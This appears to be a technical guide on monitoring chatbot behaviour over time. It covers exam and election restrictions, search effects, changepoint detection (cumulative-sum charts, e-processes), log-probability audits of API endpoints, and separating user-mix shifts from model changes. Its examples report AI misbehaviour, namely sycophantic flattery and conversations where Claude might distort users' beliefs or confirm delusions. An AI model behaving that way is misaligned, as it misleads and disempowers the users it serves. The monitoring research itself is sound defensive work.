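Providers sometimes change a chatbot's behaviour for an event on purpose. During China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, on 7–10 June 2025, Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao restricted photo recognition in exam hours to prevent cheating. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) notes that the restrictions also affected some university students. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that they extended to some replies involving keywords such as "Gaokao".

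The companies planned to do the same in 2026. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reports that the major platforms told state television in May that they would block photo-based question solving during exam hours on 7–10 June. Homework apps would also restrict their answers. The major platforms would still answer questions about daily life.

A weekly probe could easily miss a four-day rule, and a nightly one would miss a rule that applies only during exam hours. An operator who knows the exam timetable can send a photographed maths problem and an everyday text question every half hour. If the photo request fails only during exam hours while the text question keeps working, a deliberate rule is a much better explanation than an overloaded server. Other Chinese chatbots would make a poor comparison group because the companies acted together.

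Restrictions around elections can last for months after the vote. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google began limiting Gemini's answers about elections in the user's country in March 2024 and directed people to Google Search instead. All Global News' *Gemini's Political Question Limits* (2025) describes a TechCrunch test in which Gemini was still refusing such questions in March 2025, four months after the US vote. An operator who expected refusals to return to normal after polling day might have mistaken the continuing restriction for a permanent change in the model.

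During the 2024 campaign, when Google was restricting Gemini's election answers in the US, Cen and colleagues got answers about the candidates from Gemini 1.0 Pro through the API. This suggests that at least part of the restriction was in the app and not in the weights.

Google has since relaxed the rule. In June 2026, Bernard found that Gemini and Google's AI Mode were answering election questions, though the default search page still left out AI content (*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, 2026). By September, Google was adding polling places, registration deadlines and live results to Gemini, AI Mode and the AI summaries in ordinary search (Richardson, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, 2026).

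Other providers' current measures mostly add information or restrict campaign use. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes official voting information in ChatGPT and live vote counts from the Associated Press once polls close. OpenAI bans mass campaign messaging and responds to requests for images of election interference with cartoons. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that directs people with voting questions to a non-partisan website. None of the three companies gives an end date for these features, so the probes are worth continuing well after the election.

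### When search results change the answer

A chatbot with web search can give a new answer on the day of an event even though its weights are the same. The model can generate a search query, and text from the pages the search engine returns becomes part of its input. That input can change when new articles appear, the search ranking changes or a publisher blocks AI crawlers. On election night the right answer may change by the hour, so scoring accuracy requires a record of which answer was correct at what time.

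A model's recommendations can depend on its sources. In the Japanese study, Miyazaki and Hall ran the same Grok model with web search alone and with posts from X as well. Adding X raised recommendations for the left-wing party Reiwa by 1.9 percentage points and lowered those for the governing Liberal Democrats by 1.4. Given left-wing opinions, all five models in the study favoured the Communist Party over parties with similar positions. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the party's freely accessible website and newspaper, at a time when major Japanese newspapers were blocking AI crawlers. If those newspapers had lifted their blocks halfway through the campaign, the recommendations could have shifted even if the models had not changed.

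To separate such effects from a change in the model, an operator can run the same probes in three ways:

| Probe | What can change the answers |
|---|---|
| Search off | Weights, instructions, serving stack |
| Search on, with saved results | All of these, plus how the model uses search results |
| Search on, live | All of these, plus the pages and their ranking |

Suppose refusals on election questions rise by 8 percentage points with live search, by 2 points with pages saved before the event, and by 2 points with search off. The new pages then account for about 6 points, and the other 2 come from a change in the model or the software around it. If refusals had risen with saved pages but not with search off, the likely cause would be a change in how the model handles search results.

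Using saved search results requires a harness that the operator controls. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes open-source software that lets a model call a search tool but returns results chosen in advance. Hagar used it to run 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the 2026 midterms. With the search results fixed, adding a short note to the model's memory that the user preferred a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. Probes should therefore use an empty or constant memory.

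Versions of a model with and without search can differ in other settings too. In the 2024 study, the versions with search had a different prompt and a slightly higher temperature, so some of the difference between the two versions did not come from web access. It is therefore more useful to compare how much each version changed over the event than how far apart they were at the start.

The operator should also record whether each answer involved a search. In Anthropic's tests with questions about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. If a model searches more often once an event is in the news, its answers may change even if the pages stay the same.

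A model's answers may not follow events even when it has access to search. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared the 2024 models' estimates of the candidates' popularity with five polls. The median estimate was that about 60% of voters had a favourable view of Harris, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and the versions with search were not consistently closer. If the answers to a search-enabled probe don't change during an event, the operator should check the log before concluding that the model saw no new information.

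## Detecting abrupt changes as they happen

Unlike elections and exams, most server bugs and silent model updates don't have known dates, so an operator has to watch for them continuously. Online changepoint detection means deciding, as each new result arrives, whether the results have shifted. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general method, which is to compute a statistic from all the scores so far and raise an alarm the first time it passes a threshold. The operator might then investigate, fall back on another system or suspend a feature.

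A low threshold catches real changes sooner but produces more false alarms. Two numbers describe this trade-off: the average time between false alarms and the average delay between a real change and the alarm.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Suppose 4% of a chatbot's answers are flattering, and the operator scores 500 answers a day and wants to catch a rise to 6%. The operator expects 20 flattering answers a day before the rise and 30 after it. Before the rise, the daily count has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4.

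The simplest rule is to raise an alarm on any day when the number of flattering answers is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means 34 or more. This produces a false alarm about every 460 days. But after a real rise to 6%, only a quarter of days reach 34, so detection takes four days on average. The rule checks each day separately, so several fairly high days in a row don't raise an alarm if none of them reaches 34.

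The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds that evidence up. If x_t is the number of flattering answers on day t, the update rule is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 20 − 5)

The 20 is the expected count, and the 5 is an allowance that keeps S near zero while nothing has changed. The maximum prevents a run of days with low counts from offsetting a later rise. The operator raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold, here 9.

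| Day | Flattering answers | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | 0 |
| 4 | 31 | 6 |
| 5 | 29 | 10 (alarm) |

Neither day 4 nor day 5 would have triggered the three-deviation rule. The last day on which S was zero also roughly dates the change, here to just after day 3. The operator runs a second chart with the signs reversed to catch falls as well as rises.

The allowance is half the shift that the operator wants to catch. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that this choice gives the chart the shortest delay in detecting that shift among all charts with the same false-alarm interval. This is because the chart compares two hypotheses, that 4% of answers are flattering and that 6% are. A flattering answer is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate, and any other answer is 0.94/0.96 ≈ 0.98 times as likely. The product of these ratios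 favours the higher rate when more than about 4.9% of answers are flattering, close to the 5% midpoint between the two rates.

### How often it will be wrong

In units of the daily standard deviation, the allowance is k = 1.14 and the threshold is about h = 2. If daily counts followed a normal distribution, the average time to an alarm would be roughly

[e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²), with b = h + 1.166

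where Δ is the average daily movement of the sum before the maximum is applied. With no change, Δ = −1.14 and the formula gives about 520 days between false alarms. After the rise, Δ = +1.14 and it gives a delay of 2.4 days.

False alarms come about every 250 days, about half the 520 days given by the normal formula, and detection takes about 2.5 days. These figures are easy to calculate exactly from the binomial probabilities of each count, because S can take only the nine values from 0 to 8 before an alarm. The normal formula fails because counts of rare events are skewed. A day with 34 flattering answers is enough to cause an alarm on its own, and such days are about twice as common as they would be under a normal distribution.

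Raising the threshold by one answer adds only about a fifth of a day to the detection delay but makes false alarms about 1.6 times rarer. With a threshold of 14, false alarms come about every 2,400 days and detection takes about 3.5 days.

An operator who tracks many behaviours will probably need the higher threshold. Fifty independent metrics, each with a false alarm every 250 days, would together produce one every five days. (The normal formula would give one every ten days.) The higher threshold would reduce this to one every seven weeks. Related metrics, such as response length in two languages, will tend to give false alarms at the same time.

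These figures assume that the operator knows the baseline, and small errors in it matter. If the true rate is 4.5% rather than 4%, the chart with a threshold of 9 will produce a false alarm about once a month. Estimating a 4% rate to within half a point, with 95% confidence, takes about 5,900 answers, or 12 days of scoring. The figures also assume that answers are independent. Live traffic with a few heavy users violates that assumption, so it is safer to measure the standard deviation over several quiet weeks.

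A chart tuned to detect a shift of one size takes longer to detect smaller shifts. After a rise to only 5%, the sum has no upward trend and reaches the threshold by chance, after a little over a week on average.

### Removing known cycles first

A chatbot whose users ask more personal questions at weekends might flatter them 3% of the time on weekdays and 6.5% at weekends. The average over a week is 4%, but the expected daily count is 15 on weekdays and 32.5 at weekends. The chart above would raise an alarm on about four weekends in five, even though nothing had changed since the week before.

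The operator should handle the weekend alarms by subtracting each day's expected count, estimated from earlier weeks with the methods for weekly cycles, and dividing the result by that day's standard deviation. Raising the threshold until the alarms stopped would make the chart nearly useless on weekdays. The operator should fix these values in advance and update them only after checking that nothing has changed. If the software re-estimates them every night, they will gradually absorb the drift that the chart is supposed to detect.

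Seasonal adjustment can't remove a cycle that the operator hasn't seen before, and in a chatbot's first December there is no earlier December to subtract. An alarm on Christmas Eve may correctly show that the rate has risen without showing that anybody changed the model.

Trends unrelated to the calendar cause the same problem. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes attempts to detect drift within long conversations, where a decline began at the first turn and left no stable period to use as a baseline. Even in additional conversations without this background decline, a cumulative-sum rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught the drift in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. An operator should therefore set the threshold separately for each model.

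### Bayesian detection

A Bayesian detector produces a probability that the change has already happened, which can be easier to act on than a sum. The operator first has to say how likely a change is on any given day, for instance 1%. If q was yesterday's probability that the rate had already risen to 6%, today's starting point is

q + 0.01 × (1 − q)

The day's count x then multiplies the odds by

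(0.06/0.04)^x × (0.94/0.96)^(500−x)

With the five days in the table, the probability is 0.5% after day 3, 18% after day 4 and 59% after day 5. If there are 30 flattering answers on day 6, the probability rises to 93%.

This version assumes the new rate is known. A more general version tracks the run length, the number of days since the last change. Every day the current run either continues or ends, and the software keeps a probability for each possible run length. For each length, it estimates the rate from only the answers in that run, and it gives more weight to the lengths whose estimates predicted today's count well. The operator doesn't have to specify the size of the shift, and after a change the detector learns the new rate without a reset.

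However, the result depends on the assumed chance of a change. An operator who enters 1% a day assumes three or four changes a year, and will get more false alarms than one who enters 0.1%. The probabilities are also only as accurate as the model of the data, so an unmodelled weekend cycle causes as much trouble here as it does for the cumulative sum.

### Dating a change afterwards

Once a series is complete, the analyst can look at both sides of every possible changepoint. Offline segmentation divides the series into stretches with a constant rate and chooses the division that minimises

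Σ (misfit within each stretch) + β × (number of changepoints)

Without the penalty β, the best division would put every day in a stretch of its own. In a 60-day series with 500 answers a day and a rate that rises from 4% to 6% halfway through, splitting at the right day reduces the misfit, measured as minus twice the log-likelihood, by about 64. Splitting a series with no real change rarely reduces the misfit by more than 10, even at the most favourable day, so a penalty of about 10 would keep the real changepoint and reject most false ones.

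Segmentation comes too late to warn anyone, but it usually dates a change more accurately than an online alarm, because it also uses the data that came afterwards. For a jump as large as the one in this example, the estimated date should usually be right to within a day or so. The operator can then compare that date with release notes and prompt edits.

### Tests that allow continual checking

A common shortcut is to rerun an ordinary significance test whenever new data arrive. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated testing. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect using an AI judge that repeatedly scored a fixed set of human-labelled answers. In simulated streams of 1,200 items, a z-test was run on the most recent scores after every new score. Even when the judge never changed, the test raised an alarm on 75% of streams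 in one data set and 67% in another.

An e-process avoids the problem by treating the test as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In the flattery example, a gambler could start with £1, multiply it by 1.5 after each flattering answer, and multiply it by 0.94/0.96 after any other. If the true rate is 4%, the average multiplier is

0.04 × 1.5 + 0.96 × (0.94/0.96) = 1

so the bets are fair. A result known as Ville's inequality states that a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. An operator who raises an alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, however often anyone looks at the total.

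If the rate is 6% from the start, the money typically grows almost tenfold a day and reaches £20 in a day or two. But during quiet periods it typically shrinks by a factor of seven a day. After a quiet month almost nothing is left, so a real change could take several weeks to detect.

One solution is to top the gambler up to £1 whenever the total falls below that. This turns the bets into a cumulative-sum chart almost identical to the one above, because the logarithm of a day's winnings is proportional to x − 24.7. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a family of detectors built from e-processes in this way. With topping-up, the 5% limit no longer covers the whole life of the monitor, leaving only a guarantee about the average time between false alarms.

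Li solves this by setting the size of each bet from earlier results, so that the gambler stakes little while nothing seems to be happening. This e-process raised false alarms on about 3% of unchanged streams. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, average scores moved by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The e-process detected the change in 97% of streams in one data set and 83% in the other, typically after about 500 items. A cumulative-sum detector with a carefully calibrated threshold also kept false alarms low but detected the change in only 8% and 40% of streams, respectively. Li tested only one way of tuning that detector, so the comparison doesn't show that cumulative-sum detectors are weak in general, but it is much stronger evidence against repeating an ordinary test.

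### Comparing a model's output with its own past

An auditor who can't score thousands of answers a day can ask a simpler question: is the model producing the same distribution of text as before? Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, answer it by collecting several replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both versions. They compare pairs of replies position by position and count the matches. If the two versions are the same, replies from different versions should match as often as replies from the same version. The test statistic is

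(average match within sample A) + (average match within sample B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. In summer 2024 the team compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with Meta's published weights and found that 11 differed. Some differed from the original as much as a completely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but running one every hour for a year would be expensive.

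Log-probability tracking is much cheaper because it needs only one token of output. Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x" and record the log probabilities of the likeliest first tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so the method compares averages. For each token i, let a_i be its average log probability over one set of requests and b_i its average over another. With n tokens, the test statistic is

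D = (1/n) × Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

The software uses a permutation test to check whether D is larger than chance would produce. It pools the two sets, splits the requests at random into two new groups of the same size, and recalculates D, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a D at least as large as the original D. The test doesn't require the log probabilities to follow any particular distribution.

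Fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights throughout the model, so they slightly shift the probabilities for almost any prompt. Even a one-letter prompt can therefore reveal a change in, say, medical advice. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

The team tested the method on 290 modified versions of five small open models. The changes ranged from a single step of fine-tuning to the removal of all the weights. The team compared the method with model equality testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The accuracy figure in the table is the chance that a modified model gives a larger test statistic than an unmodified one, so guessing would score 0.5. The cost is for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

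| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the advantage in overall accuracy is uncertain, though the difference in cost is clear. Log-probability tracking was also far better at finding very small changes. It could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas about one in sixteen had to be removed for the algebra questions to detect it, and half for model equality testing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

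### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the endpoints. This is a little under one suspected change per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the suspected changes were in open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. The team found no changes in 19 endpoints run by OpenAI itself, but flagged one in GPT-4o served through Microsoft's Azure.

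The alarm rule for this monitoring was much stricter than the permutation test. The software compared each 24-hour window with the next and flagged a change only if D was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1. A difference of 1 in log probability means a token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. This makes most of the 37 flagged changes credible, but the monitoring probably missed many of the small changes that the method could detect in the laboratory.

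It could also miss a fault that affects only some requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, note that Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025 affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. At that rate, about four of each day's 24 hourly requests would have hit such a fault, diluting its effect on the averages.

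The team contacted four providers in mid-2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from providers, it is unclear how many of the 37 apparent changes were real or what caused them.

The method depends on access that providers can withdraw. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on that service, which made each check more expensive.

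### When a service returns only text

The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the first token. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a very low temperature, the model nearly always gives the same first token for an ordinary prompt, even after a small change to the weights. For a border input, the same small change can make one token far more likely than the other. If two tokens' scores differ by δ, one is e^(δ/T) times as likely as the other at temperature T. At a temperature of 0.01, a gap of only 0.05 turns an even split into odds of about 150 to 1.

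To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties between the top tokens should almost never occur, but rounding and fluctuations on the server make them fairly common. The researchers found at least one border input on about three quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. They then sampled each of five border inputs 50 times as a reference and three times at every later check.

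Three samples from one prompt are not enough to show a change. If an unchanged model picks evenly between two tokens, all three samples will match a quarter of the time. Averaging over five prompts and several days reduces this noise. In tests on modified open models, the method reached an accuracy of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that used only text, a zero-temperature version of model equality testing, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

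The team monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the distance from the reference stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. The change at one of them matched a public changelog, in which Together AI reported that on 29 January 2026 it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. This confirms that the method can detect a complete change of model in real use. The other seven changes had no direct confirmation, although two may be related to a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

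The method can fail when a provider hides the reasoning that comes before a model's answer, because auditors then cannot see the first token. This happened with two models on Amazon's Bedrock service.

### A detected change may not matter

A shift in the probabilities after the letter "x" doesn't show whether the model has become more flattering, less accurate or more willing to help with something dangerous. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial edit to the way the software turns tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance between two endpoints and the difference in their scores on a programming test, with distance accounting for 39% of the variation. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) reports little association between its two measures of change and accuracy on difficult science questions. However,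 large values of one measure coincided with falling success on long tasks in a computer terminal, where small errors may have more time to build up.

Passing such a test does not prove stability either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers of AI models, cautions that the test covers only the samples evaluated.

Log probabilities and border inputs are therefore most useful as a trigger. An operator can check them every hour and, when they shift, immediately run the full set of behavioural probes. These probes should use fresh answers, because the data that set off an alarm are likely to exaggerate the change. The regular probes must still continue when the hourly checks show no shift.

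## Separating a change in users from a change in the model

People ask chatbots different things depending on the time of day and the calendar, so the mix of requests will change every weekend and school holiday even if the model stays the same. When the rate of a behaviour rises, an operator can estimate how much of the rise comes from the change in mix and, with more effort, can run the old and new models on the same requests.

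### How usage follows the calendar

In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations held with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot between 7 January and 25 September 2025. They drew about 144,000 at random each day, excluding business and school accounts, and used software to assign each one a topic.

On desktop computers, work and careers overtook technology as the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy climbed during the night. In August, programming ranked above games on weekdays and below them at weekends. Language learning and science became less common in summer, while entertainment rose. Conversations about personal growth increased in the days before Valentine's Day, and those about relationships spiked on the day itself.

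Usage also shifted gradually between January and September. Programming became much less common, while society, culture and history grew the most. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think that existing users found new uses for Copilot and that less technical people joined. Separating these two explanations would require following individual users over time.

The study reports each topic's rank, not its share of traffic, which limits its value for monitoring. Health was the top topic on phones at every hour, but its share could have doubled overnight without changing its rank. A tiny change can also make two topics of nearly equal size swap places. Ranks also don't measure the volume of use. In a blog post about the study, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) describe a spike in activity around Valentine's Day, but the daily sample was roughly the same size throughout, so the published figures show only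 a change in topics.

Anthropic (2026) has since reported that in spring 2026, personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April.

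Swings of this size are more than enough to trigger an alarm. If personal use rose from 35% of traffic on weekdays to 50% on weekends, the chatbot that flatters users in 5% of work conversations and 15% of personal ones would have an overall flattery rate of 8.5% on weekdays and 10% on weekends.

School terms also affect how people use models. According to OpenAI, Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and over 180 million a week even in summer. Massenkoff, Lyubich and colleagues (2026) found in the *Anthropic Economic Index report* that coursework fell from 19% of conversations on Claude's consumer site in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Coursework fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on holiday and by 5 points where they were in term, so the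 holidays may account for about 7 points of the fall in the first group. Massenkoff and colleagues note that February's sample also overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users in the same week as the holidays.

Operators can't safely assume that their service follows the same weekly pattern as another. American homework questions to ChatGPT increase on Sunday evenings, but *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) describes a university's study assistant that students used least on Sundays and most on Tuesdays, with a daily peak around 11 a.m. On small services, a few users can also change the overall results. *EduWild* (2026) examines 35 classroom chatbots that together had 101 conversations in September 2025 and 10 in November. Five of the chatbots accounted for more than half of all conversations, so a single teacher's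 new assignment could change the overall rate of almost any behaviour.

### A behaviour that depends on the topic

A new mix of topics changes the overall rate of a behaviour only if the behaviour is more common in some topics than in others. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found very large differences between topics when they measured "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude. A conversation has this potential if it could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the model's, or hand personal decisions over to the model. They call it "potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether any harm followed.

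The sample contained 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which Claude might for example confirm a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of all conversations.

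The exact rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between "mild", which doesn't count towards these rates, and "moderate", which does. A chart in Anthropic's summary of the study shows a rate of about 9.5% for relationships. But the gap between relationships and software is probably much too wide for rating errors to explain.

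The sample also covers only about a week shortly before Christmas, when many students are finishing a term, so its overall rate describes that week and not the whole of 2025. If someone repeated the study in July and got a lower rate, the cause could be the season, a change in the model, or both. Rates for individual topics should be easier to compare across seasons, but even these may shift if relationship questions in December involve more family visits.

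### Why the rise over time has no clear cause

To look further back, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps longer than ordinary chats. They sampled 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, taking about 42,860 from every month except the last, which was incomplete. They applied the same classifiers to all of them, so a change in classifiers can't explain the trend.

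The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Part of the rise came from a change in the mix of topics. Software became less common, and the six topics with the highest rates all became more common. But the rates within those six topics also rose, so the change in mix can't explain all of it.

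Sharma and colleagues don't conclude that the model caused the rest of the rise, although the rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The increase built up over several months, whereas a new model alone might have produced a sudden step. Signs of vulnerability, such as distress or isolation, also became more common in the conversations. This could mean that users had grown more comfortable talking about their troubles, or that more vulnerable people had started giving ratings.

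Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about basic failures, which would make disempowering conversations a larger share of those that remained. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from the ratings. Thumbs-up made up 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 and 83.7% a year later. If the only change was that complaints became rarer, and none of the missing complaints involved disempowerment, the total number of ratings would have fallen by about 10%. A rate of 3% would then have become 3.3%, so fewer complaints alone would produce only a small rise. This could happen within a topic as well as overall, so even a rise within topics doesn't prove that the model changed.

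### Splitting a change into two parts

With the share w and the rate r for each group in two periods, an operator can split the change in the overall rate R exactly:

ΔR = Σ_g Δw_g × r̄_g + Σ_g w̄_g × Δr_g

Here Δ is the later value minus the earlier one, and a bar marks the average of the two. The first sum is the composition effect, the part of the change that comes from a changed mix of groups. The second is the part that comes from changed rates within groups. Demographers call this the Kitagawa decomposition.

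In the following example, the shares and the rate for "everything else" are invented. The other rates are in line with those that Sharma and colleagues found.

| Topic | Share before | Share after | Rate | Change in share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40% | 25% | 0.5% | −0.075 points |
| Relationships | 5% | 10% | 8% | +0.400 points |
| Society and health | 15% | 20% | 5% | +0.250 points |
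| Everything else | 40% | 45% | 1.5% | +0.075 points |

The overall rate rises by a third, from 1.95% to 2.6%. The increase comes entirely from the change in users, because the rate for each topic is the same before and after.

The separate rows are easy to misread because the figure for software is negative, even though the loss of software conversations helped push the overall rate up. Subtracting the average overall rate, 2.275%, from each topic's rate before multiplying by its change in share shows the topic's real influence. The total is still 0.65 points, because the changes in share add up to zero, but software now contributes 0.27 points, almost as much as the 0.29 from relationships.

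Suppose the model changes too, and the rate for relationships rises from 8% to 10%. The overall rate is then 2.8%, 0.85 points higher than before. The formula attributes 0.70 points of this rise to the change in mix and 0.15 to the change in rates. This split depends on the use of averages. Weighting the two-point rise by the old share of relationship conversations would give 0.10 points, and weighting it by the new share would give 0.20. Both weightings are valid, and the formula takes the midpoint.

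Anthropic's 2026 usage report contains a real example, though it compares two products rather than two dates. On a five-point scale, people gave Claude 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About a third of the gap came from the different mix of outputs, and the rest came from people delegating more when they asked for the same kind of output. Claude Code also uses the most capable models far more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations with Sonnet models alone. Anthropic therefore thinks the product matters more than the model. Rates within groups can likewise change because of the product or the way people use it, so the second sum in the formula does not measure the model alone.

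### Choosing the groups

The formula only works if the groups don't overlap. Sharma and colleagues let a conversation belong to several topics, so the topic shares add up to well over 100%, including about 40% for software, 38% for education and careers, and 26% for business and finance. An operator can give each conversation one main topic, or treat each combination of topics as a separate group.

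Country, language, device, type of account and time since sign-up are all worth recording alongside topic. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers, for instance, were concentrated among some users, a pattern that a breakdown by topic could easily have hidden. The model that replied is also worth recording if users can choose between models. Massenkoff and colleagues found that, among paying Claude users, 55% of computing and mathematical tasks went to an Opus model, compared with 45% of educational tasks. The overall mix of models will therefore change slightly when students go on holiday.

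A plain random sample provides too little data on small groups. About 8,200 conversations in each period are enough to detect a rise from 1.95% to 2.6%, but only about 410 of those from the earlier period would be about relationships. A rate of 8% estimated from 410 conversations has a standard error of 1.3 points. Detecting a rise from 8% to 10% takes about 3,200 relationship conversations in each period. If these make up 5% of traffic, the operator would have to score 64,000 conversations per period to find enough. The operator can score fewer by sorting the traffic with a simple topic classifier, having the judge score a fixed number of conversations from each topic, and weighting each topic's results by its share of traffic.

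### Reweighting the new traffic

Reweighting estimates what the later rate would have been with the earlier mix of users. Each later conversation gets a weight equal to its group's old share divided by its new share. In the example, a software conversation counts as 40/25 = 1.6 conversations and one about relationships as 5/10 = 0.5. The reweighted rate is 1.95%, the same as before, if the model is unchanged, and 2.05% if the rate for relationship conversations has risen to 10%.

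An operator who wants to adjust for topic, country, language and device at once will soon have more groups than conversations. Instead of grouping, the operator can train a classifier on equal numbers of November and December conversations to estimate the probability p that a conversation came from November. The operator then weights each December conversation by p/(1 − p), so those that look more typical of November count for more.

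The classifier should use only information from before the model's first reply, because later messages are partly reactions to the model. If a new model flatters people and they respond by sharing more personal problems, adjusting for those problems would remove some of the effect the operator is trying to measure.

Reweighting also fails when the two periods have too little in common. If hardly anybody asked for Christmas letters in November, those requests get weights near zero in December, so the result can't show how the model handles them. If a kind of request was common in November but almost disappeared in December, the few that remain get very large weights and make the result noisy.

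### Running both models on both sets of requests

A stronger test is to run the old and new models on requests from both periods. It doesn't depend on sorting the requests into the right groups. With the invented figures from above, the results would be:

| | Old requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.95% | 2.60% |
| New model | 2.05% | 2.80% |

Across each row, the new requests raise the rate by 0.65 points with the old model and by 0.75 with the new one. Down each column, the new model raises the rate by 0.10 points on the old requests and by 0.20 on the new ones. The model's effect is larger on the new requests because more of them are about relationships, the only topic on which the two models differ. Many pre-release tests use only old requests, and such a test would have shown half of the effect that users now experience.

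Both models should answer in the same week, with the same instructions and in random order. If the system prompt contained a date, each request should keep its original one. The operator shouldn't use the replies users received at the time as the old model's results, because the product around the model may have changed since then. Those replies are still useful as a check, because if the old model now answers November's requests differently than it did then, either something other than the weights has changed or the replay doesn't reproduce real conditions.

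Because both models answer the same requests, the test needs less data than a comparison of two separate samples. If the two models get different ratings on 10% of relationship requests, detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about 2,000 requests. An operator should also run a null test on the old model.

Long conversations are harder to replay because the user's second message responds to the first reply and may make no sense after a different one. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks avoided this by regenerating only the last reply in each conversation. Replaying only the first message also works, but both shortcuts miss behaviour that builds up over a conversation. Sharma and colleagues studied groups of conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, and found that in most groups the problem grew worse as the conversation went on. A third model could play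 the user and respond to each reply, but the results would then depend on how realistically it did so.

The most common obstacle is that the old model or the old requests no longer exist, since providers retire models and privacy rules may require operators to delete conversations after a few weeks. The test is therefore best run at every update, while both models are still in service. Operators who are allowed to keep a few thousand requests from each season, with users' consent and without personal details, can reuse them later.

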